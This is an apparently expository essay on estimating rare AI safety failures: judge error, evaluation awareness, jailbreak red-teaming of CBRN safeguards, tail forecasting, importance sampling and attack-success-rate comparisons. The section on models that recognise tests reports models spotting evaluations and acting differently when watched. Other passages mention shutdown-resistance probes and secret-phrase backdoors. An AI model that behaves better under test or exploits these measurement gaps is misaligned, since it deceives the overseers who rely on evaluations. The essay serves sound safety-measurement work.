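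In cybersecurity, the same request can come from a criminal or from someone hired to test a company's defences. Anthropic's 2026 description of the classifiers it built for Claude Fable 5 puts activities such as breaking into systems and writing attack code in a category called "high-risk dual use". Whether work in this category is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a judge that sees only the text can't know either. Anthropic blocks nearly everything in the category until it can better identify trustworthy users. It also deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin. Those blocks are false positives if the judge is meant to detect harmful requests, but not if it is meant to follow the company's blocking rule.

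Small differences in where reviewers draw the line can change a rare rate many times over. Suppose ten messages per million are clear violations and another 100 are borderline. A lenient reviewer will count ten violations per million and a strict one 110, even if both read every message correctly. Such disagreements also happen in public. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

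Researchers have the same difficulty when they label answers by hand. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers as safe, harmful or ambiguous. After they settled their disagreements, only 132 answers were labelled clearly safe or harmful. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which automated judges disagreed, so the share of unclear cases would be lower in a random sample.

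OpenAI ran into all of these problems in its October 2025 work on people in distress. It estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures describe what users write, so bad answers to such messages must be rarer still. OpenAI cautioned that because these events are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

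Psychiatrists and psychologists then rated the model's answers to difficult conversations of these kinds, and agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, depending on the topic. On at least some of the remaining answers, any label a judge chose would contradict a qualified expert. Experts would presumably agree more often on everyday answers, but the number of failures counted depends on the difficult ones.

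OpenAI's results still reflect more than measurement noise. It estimated that in real traffic, answers falling short of its standards became 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations after an update to GPT-5. If the judge made the same mistakes on both versions, the drop came entirely from real failures, which must have been at least 65% of what it flagged before the update. OpenAI also tested more than 1,000 especially hard mental health conversations, on which the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. Failures were so common in this set that a false positive rate of 0.1% or even 1% would hardly affect the result.

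When someone evades a policy by spreading a request over many innocent-looking questions, even an accurate judge will pass every answer if it reads them one at a time. In May 2026, OpenAI described recognising risks that only become clear over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signals can be subtle or buried in ordinary conversation.

Looking at whole accounts helps with this but creates more opportunities for false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per message, a user who has sent 1,000 innocent messages has a 63% chance of having been flagged at least once. A monitor that marked accounts as suspicious after one flag would therefore mark most of its heaviest users.

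### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfect judge can only assess the behaviour that a test brings out, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently from usual. Williams and colleagues gave full transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classed 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. They relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations they misclassified came from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. When GPT-5.2 wrote new answers to real conversations, the copies classed 5.12% of those as tests.

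These percentages measure what the model can work out when asked directly about a finished transcript, not whether it was thinking about tests while doing the work. A monitor separately searched the model's working notes for explicit statements that it was being tested. It found them in 26.8% of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks, none of the coding and maths tests, and 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also notice a test without writing it down.

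A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. It might refuse more often because it treats the scenario as a test, comply more readily because it treats the scenario as fiction, or behave as usual. The monitor judged that thoughts about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in the scheming and cheating tests than in answers to real conversations, which is some evidence of an effect. Running the same task with and without the clues that it is a test would provide stronger evidence.

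This study's tests didn't include a standard set of harmful requests, so the results don't directly show whether models can recognise one. They probably can, since the prompts in Kaur's comparison bore little resemblance to real messages.

If models are more careful when they recognize a test, rare failures would be even easier to miss. A model that fails on one in 1,000 harmful requests in real use, but on only one in 10,000 when it suspects a test, would usually pass a test of 1,000 prompts.

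### The best-defended harms are rare ones

A strong objection to the idea that oversight is weakest on rare failures is that developers put most of their effort into a few rare but severe harms, above all help with biological and chemical weapons. Models may therefore be best protected against those harms.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that takes very little compute uses the model's internal activity to screen every conversation, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The false positive rate that month was therefore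 at most about 0.05%, half the figure in the examples above.

People hired to break the system made roughly 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, but no attack that worked on all eight. Attackers in the same paid programme had also failed to find an attack that worked on all eight for the system's immediate predecessor, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

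The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports tests in which the research group FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated attack prompts against four models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI notes that it held some attacks back and that its result is "not a certificate of safety".

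The protection also covers only a few kinds of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI researchers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment by the companies, not to models becoming more intelligent. A rare failure is therefore often poorly guarded unless it belongs to one of the few categories with dedicated classifiers.

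Even in those categories, good protection doesn't solve the measurement problem. If one request in 100,000 sought help with such weapons, at most 2% of the requests Anthropic's system refused would be real attempts. Anthropic can accept that, because wrongly refusing a chemistry question does little harm compared with a weapon. But the number of refusals is almost no guide to how many people are trying, or how many succeed. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies publish false positive rates on harmless prompts alongside results on shared tests of their safeguards, which would at least let people compare the trade-off across companies.

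Developers can't easily extend this approach to people in distress. A classifier that blocked every conversation with a possible sign of suicidal thinking would prevent some dangerous answers, but it would also turn away many people who needed a reply.

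## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

The simplest way to measure a rare failure is to sample answers until enough harmful ones turn up. If a prompt draws a harmful answer with probability p, and a tester samples n answers, the estimate of p has a relative error of about

relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(np)

To estimate a failure rate with a relative error of 10%, the tester needs about 100 harmful answers. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, that takes about a million answers to a single prompt, or 313 million for all of StrongREJECT. If one in a billion is harmful, a single prompt takes 100 billion answers.

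Researchers have two main ways to estimate rare failure rates with far fewer samples. Forecasting measures how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolates to untested prompts. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used on reworded requests, reduces the number of answers needed to measure the failure rate of a single prompt.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Most tests record only whether the model failed on each prompt. Jones and colleagues instead record each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it makes the model fail. Two prompts may both have drawn only refusals, yet one might have a probability of one in 1,000 and the other a probability of one in a trillion. If several prompts in a small test have probabilities close to one in 1,000, a much larger set of similar prompts probably contains some that cause failures far more often.

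Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000) is the threshold for the top 0.1% of prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts is just large enough to estimate it. Q(100,000) is the threshold for the top 0.001%, which is roughly the highest probability among 100,000 prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts is too small to measure Q(100,000), so the researchers forecast it.

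They first convert each probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extrapolating it can never produce a probability above 100%. Among the riskiest prompts, the scores turned out to lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity:

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b

The researchers use ordinary least squares to fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back to a probability.

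On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds the same amount to the score, which multiplies −ln p by a constant factor. Suppose the top 1% of prompts starts at p = 0.0001 and the top 0.1% at p = 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter, and the forecast repeats that fall at every further step:

| Worst prompt among | −ln p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | measured |
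| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% | forecast |

The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time, and someone who sent it 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one. p itself rose tenfold between the two measurements. Extrapolating it directly would give 10% for the worst of 100,000 prompts and 1,000% for the worst of ten million, which is impossible.

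### How the forecasts did on Claude

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts that might draw out the answer. The researchers then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models were to reply with a particular harmful sentence. They calculated this from the probabilities the models assign to each token, without sampling any answers. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, and compared the forecast with the true value.

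The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method, called log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Larger tests reduced the average error of the straight-line forecasts, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to about 1.3 with 1,000.

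Those averages are surprisingly high for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. The overall average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer with a single forecast of 2% can't tell which group it belongs to, because the method doesn't provide error bars, which Jones and colleagues list as future work.

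The probability of one exact sentence is also a crude measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key technical term. They used tests of up to 1,000 prompts to forecast how often the worst of up to 10,000 prompts would produce the term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 orders of magnitude when they assumed that no prompt would be worse than the worst one tested. In some cases, a prompt in the larger set produced the term more than half the time although no test prompt had, and the forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases. These results are closer to what a developer wants to know, although an answer can contain the right term and still be useless.

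The same straight line can also forecast how many prompts will exceed a given probability. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, and the bell curve's by a factor of more than 4,000. The errors are this large because a modest error in the height of the tail greatly changes the number of prompts beyond a fixed point.

The method also works for behaviour that involves no attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions a business might give the model) and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve forecast.

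The straight-line forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time and overestimated it in most other cases. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) attribute some of the overestimation to how the method places scores on the line. It assumes that one prompt in 1,001 would reach the highest of 1,000 scores. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line usually climbs too fast. For safety decisions, overestimating the risk is better than underestimating it.

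### When the tail isn't straight

The forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the last measured point. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, gives this some theoretical support. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel family, has the straight tail that the method needs. Jones and colleagues explain why elicitation probabilities might belong to it by analogy with how language models improve during training. They offer this as intuition, and the evidence that the line stays straight comes from the plots.

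Schwarzer and Niekum point out that many common distributions, including the bell curve, don't have straight tails on this scale. The forecast will be too high if the scores level off as prompts get rarer, and too low if they climb faster and faster.

They tested the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The risk they measured was the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they fitted the line to prompts from a set of 250 and forecast the highest risk among another 2,050. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They picked this example because the error was large, but the second set was only about eight times the size of the first. Jones and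 colleagues extrapolated by a factor of up to 900, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, and adjusted the model to shrink the gap between the forecast from the test and the outcome in the mock deployment. The model could have closed the gap by becoming more dangerous on the test prompts, so they allowed only changes that lowered a prompt's risk. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six when they simply trained the model to reveal the password less often. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version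 of the training typically cut the error by a factor of about three. Nobody has reported trying this on a leading commercial model.

### A kind of attack that the test lacks

Even a perfectly straight line describes only the kinds of prompt used to fit it. In the earlier example, the forecast was that the worst of 100,000 prompts would work about 2% of the time. If one prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual kind of attack that works half the time, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary attacks, and the forecast would still be 2%. But a deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about five of the unusual ones on average, with a 99% chance of at least one. The worst prompt would then work 50% of the time, about 25 times the forecast.

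The developer could not have foreseen this from the test data. The ten points may lie on a perfect line, because they accurately describe how ordinary attacks behave. A better curve or a more careful fit wouldn't help, since the success of ordinary attacks doesn't indicate how well the unusual one works. As Schwarzer and Niekum put it, no forecaster given only common inputs can predict the scores of rare ones if the two are unrelated.

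Enlarging the test to 60,000 prompts would give it a 95% chance of including at least one example of this attack, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. But if someone invents the attack after the test, no increase in the test's size would have included it. The forecast therefore estimates only how bad things could get if people send many more prompts of the kinds already tested.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

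Forecasting needs an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and these are expensive to measure when they are small. Angell and colleagues reduce that cost with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it refuses less often, and sample answers from the copy instead of the original. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how much likelier or less likely the original was to write it:

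weight = probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy

Harmless answers count as zero, and the estimate of p is the average over all sampled answers. Both probabilities are easy to calculate because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose that a model can give only two harmful answers to some prompt, A and B:

| Answer | Probability under the original | Probability under the copy | Weight |
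|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Any harmless answer | 0.9999 | 0.6 | counts as 0 |

The true rate of harmful answers is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. In 1,000 answers from the copy, A and B will each appear about 200 times. The weights add up to 200 × 0.0004 + 200 × 0.0001 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The relative error is about 5%. A tester who sampled from the original would need about four million answers to get the same accuracy. With 1,000 answers, they would probably see no harmful ones.

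The method works badly if the copy gives some harmful answer much less often than the original does. Suppose the original gives a third harmful answer, C, one time in 10,000, and the copy gives it only one time in 100,000. The true rate is now 0.0002, and C has a weight of 10. In about 99 out of 100 runs of 1,000 answers, C won't appear, and the estimate will be about 0.0001, half the true rate. In the remaining run, C will appear, and the estimate will be about 0.01, 50 times the true rate. These errors average out over many runs, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. But a tester who runs the method once will almost certainly report about half the true rate, with no sign that anything is wrong.

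The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of copy. The ideal copy would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal the true rate, and a single answer would be enough to find it. Nobody can build that copy without already knowing which answers are harmful and how likely each one is. A copy that stays close to the original produces few harmful answers to learn from, and altering it more strongly produces more, but these may be ones that the original would hardly ever write.

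Angell and colleagues adjust three settings: how strongly they alter the copy, how much they blend in the original's token probabilities, and how early in the answer they switch from the copy to the original. They try random combinations on a tenth of the requests and pick the one that makes harmful answers most likely, giving more weight to answers the original would plausibly write. They then use that combination for every request.

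On the StrongREJECT requests, the resulting estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Estimating a rate of about one in 10,000, for example, took only 500 answers. The reduction is much smaller than in the example above because real harmful answers can take many forms, and no copy reproduces their proportions as closely.

The researchers also tried the method on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for every number of answers they tried, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer of the two.

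These checks cover only failures common enough to count. The researchers left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer, since they had no observed rate to compare the estimate with. Even when ten of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method may well be accurate for failure rates of one in a million, but this experiment can't confirm it.

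Importance sampling and forecasting work well together because importance sampling measures the probabilities that forecasting extrapolates. Angell and colleagues took a step toward combining them, using 7,725 rewordings of StrongREJECT requests. They estimated the risk of each rewording, then used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy. Each request had 25 rewordings divided at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups, and the second group contained almost no new requests.

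### Searching over prompts

Both ideas have a forerunner in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which varied the prompt and kept the answer fixed. It defined low-probability estimation as the problem of estimating how likely a model is to produce an output too rare to find by random sampling, given a precise description of how inputs arise. Wu and Hilton studied toy models with one, two or four layers, using random strings of tokens as input. The rare event was that the model's most likely next token would be one particular token, which had a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

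Wu and Hilton measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. One group of methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that pushed the model towards the target token. Another group extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without finding an input that triggered the event. Both groups outperformed random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation.

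The paper still calls for better methods of the second group, because searching for a failure can be hopeless even when its probability is easy to calculate. The paper's example is a hash function, which scrambles any input into an unpredictable string of fixed length. Nobody can find an input that produces a given string, even though the chance that a random input will do so is easy to work out. A search could fail in the same way on a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase.

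*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same toy models. For the rarest targets, the search methods often found no triggering input and so estimated a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method never gave an estimate of zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton had scored each estimate with a standard formula:

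loss = r − ln r − 1, where r = true rate ÷ estimate

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton used the true rates, which a tester would not have in practice, to adjust the estimates before scoring them. Under this formula, the method that overestimates beat Parulekar and Liu's new method. Under a formula that penalizes the two kinds of error more evenly, the new method was better on two of the three models and about equal on the third.

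Even the "true" rates in this work are uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the estimate of its rate has a relative error of 48%.

Parulekar and Liu's method is a form of splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer longer than 1,000 words, one in ten of those produces more than 2,000, and one in ten of those more than 4,000. Then one prompt in 1,000 produces an answer longer than 4,000 words. A tester can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample by generating new variations on the prompts that passed the previous step.

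Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate how often these models write excessively long answers. The method needs only prompts and answers, and as few as 200 were enough for an estimate. However, the prompts were strings of tokens that a mathematical procedure selected from another model's vocabulary, and they were nothing like what people type. Changing this procedure also changed the results substantially. The researchers say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behavior occurs in real use.

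In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and used Markov chain sampling to search the model's possible answers. The method starts with one answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, favoring the more extreme one. After many rounds, the collected answers include many extreme ones, and a correction similar to the one in importance sampling recovers their true probabilities.

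The researchers tested Markov chain sampling on a tiny model that writes children's stories, measuring how often the model produced text that was very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, Markov chain sampling could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. Doubling the number of rounds changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full value, so those are probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

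Splitting and Markov chain sampling both rely on a measure that changes gradually, such as length or reading difficulty, so that each step can move slightly closer to the target. Harmful compliance is harder to measure by degrees, because a slightly less firm refusal may be no closer to a dangerous answer. Dorman and colleagues note that such rare properties need a smooth substitute measure, and finding a good one for safety failures remains an open problem.

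### Access, judges and attackers who adapt

The most efficient methods need access that few testers have. The method Angell and colleagues used requires altering the model and reading its token probabilities, which for a commercial model usually means working at the company that built it. An outside tester can still estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling, then extrapolate as Jones and colleagues did, but has to pay for hundreds of answers to every prompt. Markov chain sampling works without the model's weights, but the tester must be able to have the model continue a partly written answer, which not every commercial service allows.

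Importance sampling also deliberately produces large amounts of harmful output. This is usually acceptable for text that stays inside a laboratory. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures could itself be dangerous, and give this as a reason to study extrapolation instead. The concern is greatest for agents that can act on real systems.

All the estimates depend on the judge. Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's false positives, and it can make their effect on the estimate more erratic. Suppose the original model almost always refuses a request and the copy refuses it 10% of the time, so that a typical refusal has a weight of about 10. If the judge mistakes one refusal in 1,000 answers for a harmful answer, that adds 0.01 to the estimate. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the estimate is then about 100 times too high. Reviewers should therefore start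 with the few flagged answers that have the largest weights.

The hardest assumption to satisfy, which the rule of three also requires, is that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past traffic or a small trial release, but their experiments didn't include attackers who adapt. A model wrote each prompt independently, without seeing how the target had answered the others.

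Real attackers learn from the answers they get and tell one another what works. Suppose a forecast correctly predicts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will succeed 2% of the time, and someone posts that prompt online. If its share of traffic rises from one message in 100,000 to one in 1,000, it will cause 100 times as many harmful answers, even though the model hasn't changed.

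## Why attack success rates do not rank models reliably

An attack success rate depends on the harmful goals, the attacks, the number of tries and the judge, as well as on the model. Testers who make these choices differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. 0DIN's *LLM rankings*, which score models on attacks that researchers have validated, list GPT-5.4 as the most vulnerable model, with 492 successes in 1,385 attempts. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* list it as the fourth most secure. Even two rates in the same list may not be comparable, since the number of attempts can differ between models. 0DIN made 1,683 attempts on Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example.

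### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red teaming to a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment, doctors use the two percentages to estimate survival in a wider population, including future patients. Similarly, an attack success rate estimates the probability of success under a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers have, and what methods, information and resources they can use.

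Testers also have to decide how to combine several tries at the same goal. Usually they count the goal as achieved if any try works. If each try at a goal has an independent chance p of working, then

success rate with k tries = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all goals

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates support a conclusion about which model is safer if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. For example, comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would not show which drug is better. The second is measurement validity, which requires test prompts that represent the goals in the threat model and a judge that applies the threat model's definition of success. Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, so two rates with narrow intervals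 can still fail both conditions.

### 392 tries against one

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack on Llama 2 13B-Chat, a model from 2023, compared with 0.31 for an established attack. For each request, they collected 8 answers at each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 answers in total, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. The established attack ran a 500-step search for text to add to the request, but the researchers sampled only one answer at the end.

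A request that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. If every request had the same chance, a 0.56% chance per try would be enough for a success rate of 0.89. The attack that scored 0.31 on a single try may therefore be much stronger than the one that scored 0.89 with 392 tries. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving the single-try attack 392 tries, using the intermediate texts it produced.

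They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 answers per request at each temperature setting. The chance of success on a single try stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-try average, but the small increases made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely for the requests that had started near zero.

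Simply repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, but sent each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. The best jailbreak succeeded 88% of the time, though most scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the same 160 plain requests at temperature 2 and got a success rate of 83%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best jailbreak works better.

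Some of those successes weren't safety failures. One of the "harmful" requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. On a test like this, a model that refuses harmless questions will rank as safer than one that answers them.

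### Rankings that flip

Giving every model the same number of tries per request makes the rates comparable, but the ranking may still depend on the number the tester picks. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, model A has a 1% chance per try of answering each of 60 requests harmfully, and it always refuses the other 40. Model B has a 0.1% chance per try for each of 80 requests, and it always refuses the other 20.

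| Tries per request | Requests that model A answers harmfully at least once | Requests that model B answers harmfully at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 38 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 80 |

These are averages over many runs of the test. Model B is safer when people each ask once, but model A is safer against someone who tries 10,000 times.

Angell and colleagues found a reversal like this between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Until about 1,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had answered fewer of the requests harmfully than Qwen, but after 10,000 it had answered more. A tester who stopped at 100 answers per request would have ranked Llama as safer.

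The type of attack can also reverse a ranking. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the small open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. They used 200 harmful goals and allowed ten tries at each:

| Type of attack | Success rate on Qwen3-4B | Success rate on the safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's internal calculations | 0.36 | 0.67 |
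| Rewriting by another language model | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Fixed templates | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The extra training helped against rewritten requests but made the model more vulnerable to the guided search. The researchers think this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while the guided search finds odd strings of tokens unlike those attacks. Even for rewritten requests, the ranking depended on the attacker's computing power. The original model held up better when attackers had little, and the safety-trained model did better when they had more.

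Changing the goals mattered much less. When Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated their tests on a second set of harmful goals, they got almost the same ranking of models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. This is evidence that the ranking holds when the goals change, but both tests used the same attacks and judge, so it doesn't show that the ranking holds when the attacks change.

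Some public results do include the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of breaking a model's safeguards per attempt. In November 2026, it listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, and Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures are easier to compare than rates with unknown numbers of attempts, but they don't show which model would do better after 1,000 attempts. In a public contest that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of breaking even the most resistant model at least once.

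### One judge, two error rates

A judge can also make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. Yet the measured attack success rate is 0.46 for one model and 0.60 for the other.

A judge can give two equally harmful models different attack success rates if it makes different kinds of mistake on each. Suppose each model gives 100 answers to attack prompts, 50 of them harmful. On the first model, the judge catches 38 harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 safe ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model, so checking its overall accuracy on each would not reveal the problem.

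When failures are rare, a judge's false positives alone can make one model rank as safer than another. Suppose two models each give one harmful answer in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the first model's safe answers and 0.2% of the second's, the second model's measured attack success rate will be almost twice as high.

Judges have misjudged some real models more often than others. Claude 2.1, an older model, had a particular way of refusing that two judges often mistook for a harmful answer. They rarely made this mistake with other models. Language models acting as judges may also favour their own writing. The type of attack matters too, because adding nonsense text to a request can produce confused answers that judges mistake for harmful ones. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each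 model and each type of attack.

### A model or a whole system

Two testers can also test different systems under the same product name. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of users can access with some safeguards removed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 uses classifiers to screen requests on topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles flagged requests. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal instead, unless they choose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

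*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this choice affected tests of the model's abilities. When Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, which ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

In a safety test, refusals improve the score instead. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to an imaginary system whose classifiers catch 900 of them. The main model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests, whether or not the classifiers would have caught them, and the backup model gives harmful answers to 1%.

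| What the tester measures | Harmful answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The main model without classifiers | 100 | 10% |
| The system, refusing flagged requests | 10 | 1% |
| The system, sending flagged requests to the backup model | 19 | 1.9% |

All three rates are correct. Another system with a rate of 1.5% would rank below the system that refuses and above the one that uses the backup model. The success rate also counts a harmful answer from the backup model the same as one from the main model, although the weaker model's answer may be less useful to an attacker.

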